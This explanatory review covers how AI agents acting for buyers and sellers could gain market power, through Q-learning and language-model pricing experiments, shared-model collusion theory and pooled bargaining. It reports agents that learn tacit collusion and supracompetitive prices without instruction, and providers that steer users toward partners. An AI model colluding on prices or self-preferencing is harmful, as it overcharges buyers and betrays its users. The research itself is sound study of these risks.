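# Market power of AI agents acting for users: collusion, concentration and fairness

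## AI agents, prices and market power

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to carry out tasks, such as buying, selling or pricing, for its user, the person or firm that delegated them. The agent provider is the company that supplies the agent and usually the model behind it. As more trade runs through agents, economists and competition authorities have begun to ask whether sellers, buyers or the few providers between them gain power over prices.

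Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a classified-ads market that the AI company ran in December 2025 for 69 of its employees. AI agents did all the trading, and the employees could not step in. One buyer's agent posted a request for any kind of bike and revealed that it could spend up to 100 dollars. A seller's agent offered a ten-year-old folding bike in need of repair for 75. The buyer's agent pointed to the tires and the latch and offered 55, the seller's agent proposed 65, and they agreed on that price. Anthropic ran several copies of the market in parallel. In one, a weaker model represented the seller, and the same buyer got the bike for 38 dollars.

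The buyer delegated the search, the choice of a bike, the negotiation and the decision to accept. The seller named a price in an interview beforehand and left the rest to the agent. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026) divides the work similarly, and adds that a seller can also delegate estimating how much a particular buyer would pay. Users keep some control through mandates. A buyer may set a spending cap, and a seller may limit discounts or forbid the use of certain data. Providers have been slowest to let agents handle payment.

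### What agents on the market can do

Companies that have released personal agents since mid-2026 include OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, Microsoft and xAI (Colville, 2026, *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent*). Meta launched its agent, Muse, in the United States in September. Meta says Muse can open a browser, fill out forms and negotiate for its user (quoted in ABC News, 2026, *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*). Revell (2026), in *Meta introduces Muse, a personal AI agent that can send emails*, also lists selling a car and lowering a bill.

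OpenAI's agents, called dots, gained a way to pay in November. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), the agent never sees the card details and every purchase needs a security check. Steele (2026) explains in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* that the user still reviews the items and the total and approves with a face or fingerprint scan. OpenAI expects that users will later delegate whole purchases within preset limits on amount, category and time. Some sellers are resisting. Steele reports that Amazon moved to block Muse almost immediately and that United Airlines restricts outside agents.

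Firms also delegate work to agents. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) reported in July that agents were already negotiating supplier contracts. Sellers' pricing software predates chatbots, so the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, a body of four British regulators, defines agents broadly in *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026). Its definition can include any algorithmic system that takes in data, makes decisions and carries out actions, with or without a language model.

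### Prices, surplus and collusion

Market power is the ability to move prices or terms away from the competitive level and profit from it. In a market with a handful of sellers, the competitive price, or Nash price, is the one at which no seller can gain in a single round by changing only its own price. It is usually somewhat above cost, because some buyers prefer one seller's product and will pay more for it. The monopoly price is the one a single owner of all the sellers would set to maximise their joint profit. Any price above the competitive price is called supracompetitive.

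Buyers can also hold market power, called buyer power, which they use to get lower prices or better terms from sellers. A supermarket chain has buyer power when a supplier cannot afford to lose the chain's orders, but a single shopper almost never has it.

Consumer surplus is what buyers were willing to pay minus what they paid. Suppose the folding bike was worth 90 dollars to its buyer and the seller would have accepted 30. At a price of 65 dollars, the buyer's surplus is 25 dollars and the seller's gain is 35. At 38 dollars, the buyer's surplus rises to 52 and the seller's gain falls to 8.

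Collusion can be explicit or tacit. In explicit collusion, rivals agree on prices, whether in person or by message. In tacit collusion, they keep prices high without an agreement because each expects the others to punish undercutting. Economists call this punishment enforcement. Rivals typically respond with a price cut of their own, which makes undercutting unprofitable.

A high price alone does not establish tacit collusion. Software may charge too much because it never tried charging less. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025), a survey for economists, describes work by Abada and Lambin that traces some apparent collusion between learning algorithms to this lack of exploration. When Abada and Lambin forced the algorithms to explore more, prices moved back toward the competitive level. Evidence of tacit collusion therefore has to show that the algorithms enforce the high price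 as well as charge it.

### Three routes to market power

Agents could create market power through coordination, pooling or steering. The routes differ in who gains and who pays.

Coordination happens between agents that act for rivals. Pricing agents of competing sellers might settle on prices above the competitive level, and the DRCF warns that they may do so even if no one who built or deployed them intended it. Agents bidding for firms that buy the same input could likewise hold their bids down, at the supplier's expense.

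Pooling happens when one provider acts for a very large number of users. A provider that directs the travel bookings of millions of people could tell a hotel chain to cut its rates or lose their business, which is buyer power that no traveller has alone. Pooling is more harmful when competing sellers all leave their pricing to one provider, because the provider can raise their prices together. Lawyers call coordination among rivals through a common supplier or intermediary "hub and spoke".

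Pooling can also move prices without anyone intending it. In a monoculture, many users rely on the same or similar models, so their choices and errors are correlated. Hadfield and Koh explain that agents will sometimes buy things their users did not really want. These mistakes don't distort market prices if each buyer is small and the mistakes are independent and average out to zero. But a million agents running on one model may all favor the same marketplace, in which case their mistakes don't average out.

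Steering is a provider's use of power over its own users. The main form is self-preferencing, in which an intermediary favours its own or its partners' products over better offers. Colville expects a dominant provider to charge merchants heavy commissions and to rank partners and advertisers first, and the DRCF raises a similar worry about undisclosed partnerships. Colville's article is an opinion piece, and the abuses it describes are forecasts. Its central condition, that steering is profitable only while users cannot easily switch providers, is still sensible. The risk therefore depends heavily on how many users each provider has and how easily they can leave, which are factual questions.

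The same company can both pool its users' demand and steer their choices. The scale that helps it win a discount from a hotel chain also lets it charge that chain for a place at the top of the list, and users may see only the discount.

Agents could also weaken market power. Hadfield and Koh note that agents may search more easily than people and know more about what is on offer, and that both make sellers compete harder. The net effect on prices cannot be settled by definition.

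### The standard pricing game

Most experiments on coordination use the same small market model, which Emilio Calvano and three co-authors introduced to this field in 2020 with two sellers. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) uses a version with four. In each round, the sellers post prices simultaneously, buyers respond, and each seller then learns all four prices and its own sales and profit.

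Demand shifts smoothly toward the cheaper seller, following what economists call the logit formula:

$$q_i = \frac{e^{(a-p_i)/\mu}}{\sum_{j=1}^{4} e^{(a-p_j)/\mu} + e^{a_0/\mu}}$$

Here $q_i$ is the share of buyers who buy from seller $i$, and $p_i$ is that seller's price. Product quality, $a$, is 2 for every seller, and the value of buying nothing, $a_0$, is 0. The sum in the denominator runs over all four sellers, and $e$ is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.72. The parameter $\mu$, set at 0.25, measures how different buyers consider the products. If $\mu$ were tiny, nearly everyone would buy from the cheapest seller. At 0.25, a seller that charges 0.25 less than a rival sells about 2.7 times as much.

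Each unit costs $c = 1.00$ to make, so a seller's profit per round is $\pi_i = (p_i - c)\,q_i$. A seller that cares only about the current round raises its price until the extra margin no longer makes up for the lost buyers, and with logit demand that point has a simple form:

$$p_i - c = \frac{\mu}{1-q_i}$$

When all four sellers satisfy this condition at once, the price is 1.33 and each earns 0.0815. A single owner of all four products would worry only about buyers who stop buying, not those who switch between products, so the owner's margin is $\mu$ divided by the share of buyers who buy nothing. The monopoly price is therefore 2.05, and the profit per product is 0.2011, about two and a half times the competitive profit.

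Sellers have a strong incentive to undercut the monopoly price. Lee calculates that if three sellers hold that price and the fourth drops to 1.50, the fourth seller's profit jumps from 0.20 to 0.34 and each rival's falls to 0.08. The monopoly price therefore cannot last in a single round. If the game is repeated and the rivals respond by returning to the competitive price, the undercutter earns about 0.12 less in every later round than it would have by keeping the monopoly price, which wipes out the one-off gain of 0.14 by the second round of punishment.

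To compare markets, researchers put average profit on a common scale, the collusion index:

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar{\pi} - \pi^N}{\pi^M - \pi^N}$$

In this formula $\bar{\pi}$ is the average profit per seller, $\pi^N$ the competitive profit and $\pi^M$ the monopoly profit. The index is 0 at the competitive level and 1 at the monopoly level. If all four sellers charge 1.60, each earns 0.1428 and the index is (0.1428 − 0.0815) / (0.2011 − 0.0815), or 0.51. The sellers earn about half of the extra profit that full collusion would bring, although their price is only 37 percent of the way from the competitive price of 1.33 to the monopoly price of 2.05.

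The table applies the same formulas to five prices, each charged by all four sellers. Consumer surplus is the average per buyer, which in a logit market equals $\mu$ times the natural logarithm of the denominator in the demand formula. Total gains are consumer surplus plus the four sellers' profits.

| Price | Buyers who buy nothing | Profit per seller | Collusion index | Consumer surplus | Total gains |
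|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.20 | 1% | 0.0495 | −0.27 | 1.15 | 1.35 |
| 1.33 (competitive) | 2% | 0.0815 | 0 | 1.02 | 1.35 |
| 1.60 | 5% | 0.1428 | 0.51 | 0.76 | 1.33 |
| 2.05 (monopoly) | 24% | 0.2011 | 1 | 0.36 | 1.16 |
| 3.00 | 93% | 0.0341 | −0.40 | 0.02 | 0.15 |

The index is negative when prices are very low or very high. At a price of 1.20, sellers are in a price war and buyers do well. At 3.00, the price is so far above the monopoly level that 93 percent of buyers leave without buying, which ruins profits and leaves buyers with almost no benefit. Because a negative index alone could make the second market look competitive, Lee also reports a price index, which uses the average price instead of average profit. This index is about 2.3 when the price is 3.00 and below zero when it is 1.20.

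The game has a major limitation for studying agents that buy, because it models buyers as a group that only reacts to posted prices. These buyers cannot haggle, threaten to leave or join forces, so the game can measure sellers' power but not buyers' power.

### Efficiency and fairness

Efficiency concerns the total gains from trade, and fairness concerns who gets them. The folding bike created 60 dollars of gains at either price, so the two sales were equally efficient. The 27-dollar price difference only moved money from one employee to another.

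In the pricing game, raising the price from 1.33 to 1.60 reduces total gains by about 1 percent but consumer surplus by a quarter. Collusion at that level is almost entirely a transfer from buyers to sellers, so someone who looked only at efficiency would hardly notice it. At the monopoly price, the loss in total gains is larger. Buyers lose 0.66 and sellers gain 0.48, and the remaining 0.18 is lost because people who would have paid the cost of the product go without it.

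Fairness in agent markets should be judged by more than one standard. *Equal terms for equal users* means that two people who want the same thing get the same deal, whichever agent they have. The bike's seller did not get equal terms, since a weaker model cost that person 27 dollars. *No loss to people without agents* means that people who shop for themselves do not pay more because others use agents. *A fair split between users, sellers and providers* means that no one party keeps most of the gains from a transaction, once commissions and fees are counted.

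These standards can conflict. If a hotel chain gives one provider's users a discount and recovers the money from everybody else, the users are on equal terms with each other but people without agents are worse off. Personalised pricing raises a similar difficulty. Xie cites a field experiment by Dubé and Misra in which personalised prices raised expected profit by 19 percent and cut total consumer surplus by 23 percent compared with the best uniform price, although more than 60 percent of consumers got a lower price.

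A fairness rule can also prevent beneficial trades. Xie shows that two agents under the same rule for sharing the surplus may fail to trade, because each applies the rule to its own estimate of what the product is worth. Suppose both agents must insist on an even split when negotiating the sale of a bike. The seller's minimum is 30 dollars and the bike is worth 90 to the buyer, but the seller's agent wrongly estimates that it is worth 110 to the buyer. The seller's agent then holds out for 70, while the buyer's agent will pay no more than 60. The sale fails, and the 60 dollars of gains are lost.

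## Theory of tacit collusion between agents

When the four-seller pricing game is repeated, sellers can respond to a rival that undercuts the monopoly price of 2.05 by returning to the competitive price of 1.33. Whether this threat can prevent undercutting depends first on how much sellers care about later rounds.

### How patient sellers must be

Economists measure patience with a discount factor, $\delta$, between 0 and 1. A profit of 1 in the next round is worth $\delta$ today, the same profit a round later is worth $\delta^2$, and so on. A profit of $\pi$ in every round from now on is therefore worth $\pi/(1-\delta)$.

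Suppose each seller follows a rule known as a grim trigger: charge 2.05 as long as everyone else does, and charge 1.33 for ever once anyone has undercut. A seller that holds the monopoly price earns 0.2011 in every round. A seller that cheats will choose the most profitable cut, which the demand formula puts at a price of about 1.60. At that price it serves 59 percent of buyers and earns 0.3551 once. From the next round on it earns only the competitive profit of 0.0815. Holding the price is at least as good as cheating if

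$$\frac{0.2011}{1-\delta} \;\ge\; 0.3551 + \frac{\delta \times 0.0815}{1-\delta}$$

Multiplying both sides by $1-\delta$ and solving for $\delta$ gives

$$\delta \;\ge\; \frac{0.3551-0.2011}{0.3551-0.0815} = \frac{0.1540}{0.2736} \approx 0.56$$

Sellers need less patience to sustain milder collusion. If all four charge 1.60, a seller that cheats does best by cutting its price to about 1.41, which raises its profit only from 0.143 to 0.164, so a discount factor of 0.26 is enough to sustain the collusion. Collusion is also easier to sustain with fewer sellers. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) puts the threshold at about 0.40 for two sellers charging the monopoly price.

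Most firms would pass these tests easily. A discount factor of 0.56 corresponds to an interest rate of 78 percent per round, and with pricing software a round may last a day or only a few minutes. The condition is harder to meet when rivals are slow to notice a price cut. If they take 30 rounds to respond, the cheater keeps its extra profit for that long and the threshold rises to 0.98. A seller should also discount the future more heavily if it expects the market to close or a rival to switch to different software.

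An agent built on a language model usually has no discount factor in its code, so its patience must come from its training and instructions. In the simulations, Lee prompted agents to seek the highest cumulative profit "over the long run" and told them that the game would last an unknown number of rounds. A user who asked for the best possible sales this week might get a much less patient agent.

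The calculation shows that four patient sellers could sustain the monopoly price, but not that they will, because it assumes they already follow the grim trigger and expect the others to do the same. It leaves out how they came to do so. Charging the competitive price in every round is also an equilibrium, whatever the discount factor, and so are many price paths between the competitive and monopoly levels. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) explains that repeated-game theory establishes which outcomes can last but not which one a given learning process will reach. People can agree on an outcome by talking. For agents that don't communicate, the outcome depends on how they learn, how fast they can change prices and whether they share a model.

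### Q-learning

Calvano and his co-authors gave economists the first clear case of software that found collusive strategies by itself. They used Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that dates from 1989. Each seller keeps a table with an entry $Q(s,a)$ for every situation $s$ and every price $a$ it might charge. The situation is the set of prices from the previous round, and the entry is the seller's estimate of the total discounted profit it will earn by charging $a$. After each round, the seller updates the one entry it has just used:

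$$Q(s,a) \;\leftarrow\; (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\pi + \delta \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the profit just earned, $s'$ is the new situation, and the learning rate $\alpha$ sets how much new experience overrides old. The seller normally charges the price with the highest entry but sometimes explores by picking a price at random. All its prices are random at first, and the share of random prices then falls toward zero.

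With two sellers and 15 possible prices, each table has 3,375 entries. The sellers knew nothing about demand and could not communicate. Once their behaviour had settled, the average collusion index was between 0.70 and 0.90, depending on the learning rate and the amount of exploration.

To find out why neither seller undercut the other, Calvano and colleagues forced one of them to cut its price for a single round. The other cut its price in response, and in most cases both returned to the old price within five to seven rounds. The forced cut lost money in more than 95 percent of cases. The sellers never learned a grim trigger, which punishes a price cut permanently, because a seller that explores will eventually undercut by accident, and permanent punishment would then trap both at low prices.

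The sellers also priced almost competitively where theory predicts that collusion cannot last. Sellers with no memory of past prices cannot punish a rival's price cut, and their profits stayed close to the competitive level. At a discount factor of 0.35, below the threshold for collusion between two sellers, the index fell to 0.16, and the coarse price grid could account for about 0.12 of that. Adding sellers weakened collusion but did not end it, with the index at 0.64 for three sellers and 0.56 for four.

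Q-learning is too slow to be a realistic threat in most shops. With mid-range settings, the sellers needed 850,000 rounds on average to settle, or about eight years at one price change every five minutes. A firm could train its software in a simulation first, but much of what it learned would not carry over to a real rival. When Calvano and colleagues matched trained sellers with new partners, the index dropped from 0.85 to about 0.20, although it recovered in less than a tenth of the time the original training took. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) attributes this fragility to sellers learning strategies that work only with the partner they trained with.

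The slowness is no reassurance about language models, which arrive with knowledge of business and pricing. In runs of only 300 rounds with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Fish and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), recorded a median price of 1.72. That is a little over halfway from the two-seller competitive price of 1.47 to the monopoly price of 1.92. (They added these runs to the paper in 2026.)

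### Collusion or too little exploration

Abada and Lambin (2023) argue in *Artificial Intelligence* that too little exploration can look like collusion. They studied learning algorithms that operate batteries, buying and selling stored power using only past market prices and their own payoffs. The algorithms quickly reached decisions that looked collusive. In a pricing game, an algorithm may try a low price a few times while its rival is still behaving erratically, get a poor result and never try that price again.

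*Algorithmic collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2023) examines when pricing algorithms arrive at high prices without colluding. Two algorithmic sellers offered identical products that cost 1 to make and that buyers would purchase at any price up to 2. The sellers had no memory, so neither could punish the other, which made collusion impossible. Some sellers explored prices at random. Others used optimistic initialisation, which means they started with unrealistically high estimates of what each price would earn and tried another price whenever one earned less than expected. The random explorers almost always ended at 1.07, the lowest available price above cost, while the optimistic sellers ended far above cost.

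Optimistic sellers also kept prices high when they had memory but cared only about the current round. Calvano and colleagues call such outcomes spurious collusion. Sellers with memory, patience and random exploration again learned to punish, so the exploration critique does not refute the 2020 result.

Whether collusion is genuine or spurious affects how better software will change prices. In the 2020 experiment, most sellers that were not playing a best response to their rival lost less than 0.5 percent of their profit as a result, so even a much smarter opponent could have gained little from them. Sellers in spurious collusion forgo much more profit. *Collusion by mistake*, by Lambin, Abada and Tchakarov, shows in simulations that some more sophisticated algorithms exploit the seemingly collusive ones, and suggests that progress in AI may therefore solve the problem in some situations.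 That is plausible where prices are high only because agents have not found a more profitable strategy. But an agent whose rival really does retaliate has good reason to keep its price high, and a smarter agent will learn this sooner.

Outcomes alone do not show whether trading algorithms are holding back strategically or have merely over-learned from bad results. Hadfield and Koh describe a study by Dou, Goldstein and Ji in which the algorithms learn, because of noise, to avoid aggressive trades, even profitable ones. Goldstein told Fortune that both kinds of bots "basically converge" to the same pattern.

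Language models don't fill in a table of values from scratch as Q-learning does, so we can infer little about them from the details of Q-learning. But they could still explore too little. For example, an agent that finds a satisfactory price and writes itself a note to keep it may never learn how much it would have earned by charging less.

### Learners that compete prices down

Some learning rules prevent high prices altogether, at least in the simplest market. The theory uses regret, the extra profit an agent could have earned with hindsight. *External regret* compares the agent's profit with what the best single price would have earned throughout. *Swap regret* is stricter. For each price the agent used, it compares the profit on those occasions with what some other price would have earned on the same occasions.

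In a winner-takes-all game, products are identical and the cheapest seller serves every buyer. Bichler and colleagues cite a theorem for this game: if two sellers' swap regret shrinks to zero, their average profits fall to at most the margin of one price step, the smallest price change the game allows. The rough argument starts from the highest price that either seller still uses. A seller charging that price makes sales only when its rival charges the same, and then it gets half the buyers. It would have won all of them by charging one step less on those occasions, so a seller with no swap regret must stop using the top price. The same argument then applies to the next price down, and so on until prices are almost at cost.

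Low external regret does not rule out collusion, because two sellers can vary their high prices in step so that no single fixed price would have earned either of them more profit.

Bichler and colleagues also tested every pairing of seven standard learning algorithms, including each against itself, for 10 million rounds. One of the seven, UCB, favours prices whose value is still uncertain. Of the 21 pairings without UCB, 20 ended at competitive prices, but when UCB played against itself, prices stayed near the ceiling. UCB's exploration relies on optimistic estimates, much like that of the sellers in the 2023 paper, so too little exploration may again explain the high prices.

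*Sticky Collusion* cites earlier work in which a single seller with a no-regret strategy breaks up algorithmic collusion, so one such competitor may be enough to protect buyers.

These results are of little help in predicting what firms will deploy. A standard regret-minimising learner evaluates prices by their past payoffs and ignores how today's price will affect its rivals tomorrow. A language model can take that effect into account, and Bichler and colleagues note that it may pass up a profitable price cut because it predicts that the rival will respond with lower prices. Nothing in a typical prompt commits an agent to low swap regret. Firms also have little reason to choose software that competes away their profits if they can buy software that doesn't.

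### Faster software without collusion

Pricing software can raise prices without following a collusive strategy or making mistakes. In the model in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2023), sellers differ in how often they can change prices, and each can adopt a rule that sets its price based on its rivals' prices. Brookings' *Are online prices higher because of pricing algorithms* stresses that encoding such a rule in software commits the firm to it in the short run.

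In the two-seller version of the pricing game, each seller charges 1.47 and earns 0.223 if both set prices at the same time. Suppose instead that one seller has fast software that always charges 0.10 less than its slower rival. The slow seller cannot win customers from the fast one by cutting its price, because the fast seller's price falls with it at once. The slow seller's best price is now 1.97, and the fast seller charges 1.87. The slow seller earns 0.287 and the fast one 0.384. Average profit rises 98 percent of the way from its level under simultaneous pricing to the monopoly level, although neither seller has threatened to punish the other.

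In *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing* (Brown and MacKay, 2025), a single firm with faster pricing and some ability to commit can raise prices substantially even if its slower rival maximises only short-run profit and cannot collude. The rival therefore needs no patience, and the critical discount factor is irrelevant to it. In a letter to the UK's Competition and Markets Authority, MacKay and Brown point out that the firm with the better algorithm can charge lower prices than its rivals, so an authority that looks only for the stable, equal prices of a textbook cartel may miss the problem.

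This outcome depends heavily on the fast seller's commitment to its pricing rule. Once the slow seller has posted 1.97, the fast one could earn 0.427 by dropping to 1.68. A fixed line of code prevents that, but an agent that reconsiders every price might make the cut, and the slow seller would then have no reason to post 1.97. The slow seller must also understand the rule or learn it from experience.

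Language-model agents may well be the slow sellers, because querying a model for every price is expensive. Some of Bichler and colleagues' set-ups call the model only once every 25 or 50 rounds. A shop with such an agent could easily face a rival whose simple script reprices every few minutes.

### Rivals that share one model

Cao and Hu (2026), in *LLM Collusion*, study two competing sellers that take pricing advice from the same pre-trained language model. In each round, each seller charges either a high or a low price. The profits depend on a number $r$ between 1 and 2, which measures how attractive high prices are. Both earn $2r$ if both charge the high price and 2 if both charge the low one. If they differ, the high-priced seller earns $r$ and the low-priced seller earns $2+r$. With $r = 1.5$, one seller's profits are:

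| | Rival charges high | Rival charges low |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller charges high** | 3 | 1.5 |
| **Seller charges low** | 3.5 | 2 |

The low price earns 0.5 more whatever the rival does, so a single round should end with both sellers at the low price.

Two parameters describe the model. The *propensity*, $\theta$, is the probability that the model is in a high-price mode in a given round, and both sellers face the same mode. The *output fidelity*, $\rho$, is the probability that a seller's recommendation matches the mode, and it lies between 0.5 and 1. Mismatches are independent across the two sellers. Both sellers therefore receive a high-price recommendation with probability $\theta\rho^2 + (1-\theta)(1-\rho)^2$, and they receive different recommendations with probability $2\rho(1-\rho)$.

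After every batch of $b$ rounds, the provider retrains the model on the prices and profits of both sellers. Retraining shifts the log-odds of the high-price mode:

$$\ln\frac{\theta_{n+1}}{1-\theta_{n+1}} = \ln\frac{\theta_n}{1-\theta_n} + \gamma_n \bar{D}_n$$

In this formula, $\bar{D}_n$ estimates how much more sellers earned on average after a high recommendation than after a low one, and $\gamma_n$ is a step size that shrinks over time. If sellers earned more after high recommendations, the model becomes more likely to make them.

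The critical level of fidelity is easiest to find at $\theta = 1/2$, the propensity at which high prices first become able to win. Let $m = \rho^2 + (1-\rho)^2$ be the probability that both sellers get the same advice. A seller told to price high earns $2rm + r(1-m)$ on average, and one told to price low earns $2m + (2+r)(1-m)$. The high recommendation does better when $m > 1/r$. Solving for $\rho$ gives Cao and Hu's threshold:

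$$\rho_c = \frac{1+\sqrt{(2-r)/r}}{2}$$

With $r = 1.5$, the sellers must get matching advice more than two-thirds of the time, which requires a fidelity above 0.789. At a fidelity of 0.70, high-price recommendations earn 2.37 on average and low-price ones earn 2.63, so retraining pushes the model toward low prices. At 0.85, the averages are 2.62 and 2.38, so retraining pushes it toward high prices.

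Below the threshold, the propensity falls to zero from any starting point. Above it, the propensity has two stable values, and if batches are large, which one it reaches depends on where it starts. At a fidelity of 0.85, a model that starts with a propensity below 0.154 ends at zero, and one that starts higher ends at 0.846. At 0.846, both sellers charge the high price in 61 percent of rounds, and exactly one does in another 26 percent.

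The propensity stops short of 1 because a seller that gets a rare low recommendation usually faces a high-priced rival and earns 3.5. These occasional low prices also make the pattern harder to detect. The model moves to full collusion only with perfect fidelity, and then from any starting point strictly between 0 and 1.

Small batches add noise, which can push a model across the line between collusive and non-collusive outcomes. Cao and Hu ran 20 simulations for each of several batch sizes, all with a fidelity of 0.85 and a starting propensity of 0.5. With one round per batch, 15 percent ended in the collusive outcome. The share was 70 percent with four rounds, 95 percent with 16 and 100 percent with 64. Cao and Hu expect real batches to be large because providers release major updates only every 6 to 12 months.

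Cao and Hu warn that firms raise fidelity when they lower a model's temperature, the setting that controls randomness in its output, to get reproducible prices. Sellers also raise it by following the advice more faithfully. Cao and Hu expect real models to start above the dividing line because their training text is full of business writing about the benefits of coordinated pricing.

The theory depends on a mistake about cause and effect in the retraining step. A seller told to price high earns more on average because its rival has probably received the same advice. If that seller alone had switched to the low price, it would have earned 0.5 more. A provider that compared profits while holding the rival's price fixed would see this, and retraining would favour low prices at any fidelity.

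The shared mode is also a strong assumption. Two sellers who query the same model get advice that reflects the same general tendencies, but their queries needn't share the same random draw. If each query drew its mode independently, the advice would be uncorrelated and the high price would always do worse. Something else would have to correlate the recommendations, such as news about demand that both sellers include in their prompts. Cao and Hu note that real queries contain each seller's own history, which could make the recommendations diverge, and that they have not worked out the case of more than two sellers.

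The feedback loop is the least documented part of the theory. Cao and Hu cite default settings at Google and Anthropic, and an opt-in programme for developers at xAI, as evidence that providers train on user data. None of these examples shows a provider rewarding a model for the profits of competing sellers. Without such rewards, a shared model could still give similar advice, but it would not learn to favour high prices in the way the theory describes.

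It is also unclear how much buyers would be protected if sellers used different providers. The first version of the paper warns that models from different companies share training text and are sometimes trained on one another's outputs. The June revision, *Supracompetitive Pricing Under AI Monoculture* (Cao and Hu, 2026), lists provider diversity among the factors that push a market toward competition. Both can be true if using different providers reduces the correlation between sellers' models without removing it. Any remaining correlation could still matter to buyers. *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (Jo, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) models firms whose predictions are correlated because they use similar data or similar pre-trained models, and finds that consumers do worse as the correlation rises.

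## Theory of pooled bargaining power

Sellers that take advice from the same model may end up with similar prices even if nobody intends it. A provider can also gain power over prices more directly, by negotiating for all its users at once. Agranat and Gal (2025), in *Fueling Concentration*, argue that this power grows with the number of users and will leave a few agents dominant. They mainly discuss agents that buy, where pooling would push prices down.

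### From delegation to a dominant agent

A shopper who lets an agent decide where to buy also gives it the power to refuse an offer. An agent with many users can therefore withhold all their purchases together, even if their instructions differ. Agranat and Gal imagine an agent that represents 25 percent of the buyers at Target, an American retail chain. Target may accept the agent's terms to avoid losing a large part of its sales.

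The agent can also pool purchases of different products. Suppose it represents 20 percent of flashlight buyers, 15 percent of tomato buyers and 10 percent of mug buyers. None of these shares would raise concern on its own, but Target sells all three products, so Agranat and Gal expect the agent to have much more bargaining power over Target than one would infer from each share separately.

An agent that gets better terms then attracts people who are new to agents and some users of other agents, which further increases its bargaining power. Network scientists call this preferential attachment, and it tends to produce a few very large hubs. Agranat and Gal conclude that the market for agents may tip, with rivals falling behind and eventually leaving even if their software is just as good. They consider this a more neglected barrier to competition than data, much of which a new provider can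 buy, copy or generate.

The weakest step in the argument is the assumption that more users bring better terms. If an agent represents a quarter of Target's buyers and talks fail, Target loses their business, but they also lose access to Target. *Buyer power and mutual dependency in a model of negotiations*, by Inderst and Montez, therefore treats size as a source of mutual dependency, not simply of power. In its model, a larger buyer pays more per unit than a smaller one when buyers' bargaining power is low enough.

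### When a larger group pays less

Suppose one seller faces 10,000 buyers who each want one unit of a good that is worth $100 to them, and every negotiation splits the gains from trade equally. If each unit costs $60 to make, a sale creates gains of $40 and the price is $80. An agent for 2,500 buyers negotiates over gains of $100,000 instead of $40, but an equal split still leaves each user with $20, so pooling does not change the price.

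Now suppose marginal cost, the cost of making one more unit, rises evenly from $40 for the first unit to $80 for the last. The average is still $60. A lone buyer negotiates with a seller that expects to serve the other 9,999 buyers anyway, so the sale adds the most expensive unit. The gains are only $20, and the buyer pays $90. An agent for 2,500 buyers negotiates over the last 2,500 units, which cost $75 on average, and its users pay $87.50. An agent for all the buyers negotiates over the whole output and pays $80. For an agent with a share $s$ of the buyers, the price is

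$$p(s) = \frac{100 + (80 - 20s)}{2} = 90 - 10s$$

When one buyer walks away, the seller loses little profit because it avoids making its most expensive unit. When a large group walks away, the seller also loses the larger profits on units that are cheaper to make.

Falling marginal costs reverse the result. If the first unit costs $80 and the last $40, a buyer bargaining alone adds a $40 unit and pays $70. An agent for 2,500 buyers pays $72.50 per unit, and an agent for everyone pays $80. An agent for the whole market has to cover the expensive early units, which small buyers can leave to others. Pooling could therefore raise the prices users pay for products like software, where the first copy is expensive to produce and later copies cost almost nothing.

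The general condition, from Chipty and Snyder's *The Role Of Firm Size In Bilateral Bargaining* (1999), is that a merger of buyers strengthens their bargaining position if the supplier's surplus function is concave and weakens it if the function is convex. Rising marginal costs make the function concave, meaning that each extra unit adds less surplus than the one before, and falling marginal costs make it convex.

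*Buyer Power and Supplier Incentives* (Inderst and Wey, 2007) shows that limited capacity has a similar effect to rising costs. Suppose 110 travellers want rooms in a hotel that has 100. If one traveller walks away, the hotel fills the room from the queue. If an agent takes 50 travellers elsewhere, the hotel cannot replace them all and 40 rooms stay empty, which gives the agent leverage.

Normann, Ruffle and Snyder (2007), in *Do buyer-size discounts depend on the curvature of the surplus function?*, tested the cost condition in a laboratory with 72 people. Each market had a seller, two small buyers who wanted one unit each and a large buyer who wanted two. A unit was worth 100 points to a buyer, and producing all four always cost the seller 80. Buyers made bids, which the seller could only accept or reject. With rising costs, in the second half of the experiment, large buyers bid an average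 of 39.5 points per unit and small buyers 44.8. Sellers still rejected 40 percent of the small buyers' bids and only 10 percent of the large buyers'. With constant or falling costs, large and small buyers bid almost the same per unit.

The discount appeared where theory predicted it, but was much smaller than the predicted gap between 37.5 and 60. The experiment also found no support for the reversal under falling costs. When costs are falling and buyers make take-it-or-leave-it bids, theory allows many outcomes, including equal prices, so the reversal is less certain than the discount.

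Agranat and Gal's example fits the theory poorly. A general retailer with full shelves probably has a cost per item that stays roughly constant as sales rise, or falls if its suppliers give volume discounts. Based on costs alone, an agent would have more leverage over a hotel on a busy weekend than over Target.

Pooling across products doesn't solve this problem. If an agent threatens to take its users' flashlight, tomato and mug purchases away from Target, Target could lose more, but the users would also have to buy more items elsewhere. If the products don't affect each other's costs, a joint negotiation splits the same total gains as three separate ones.

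### Negotiation costs and substitutes

Size can still help when costs are constant, because negotiating is expensive. Suppose the seller posts a price of $100 and a negotiation takes $5,000 of staff time. A lone buyer can't justify that for a $40 gain, but for an agent with 2,500 users it comes to $2 each. If the seller and users split the remaining $38 equally, each user pays $81 in total, including half of the $2 negotiating cost. That is $19 less than the posted price they would pay without pooling.

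AI agents may erode this advantage. If haggling costs the agents on each side only a few cents, a lone buyer's agent might get the same $80, and joining a large group would add nothing.

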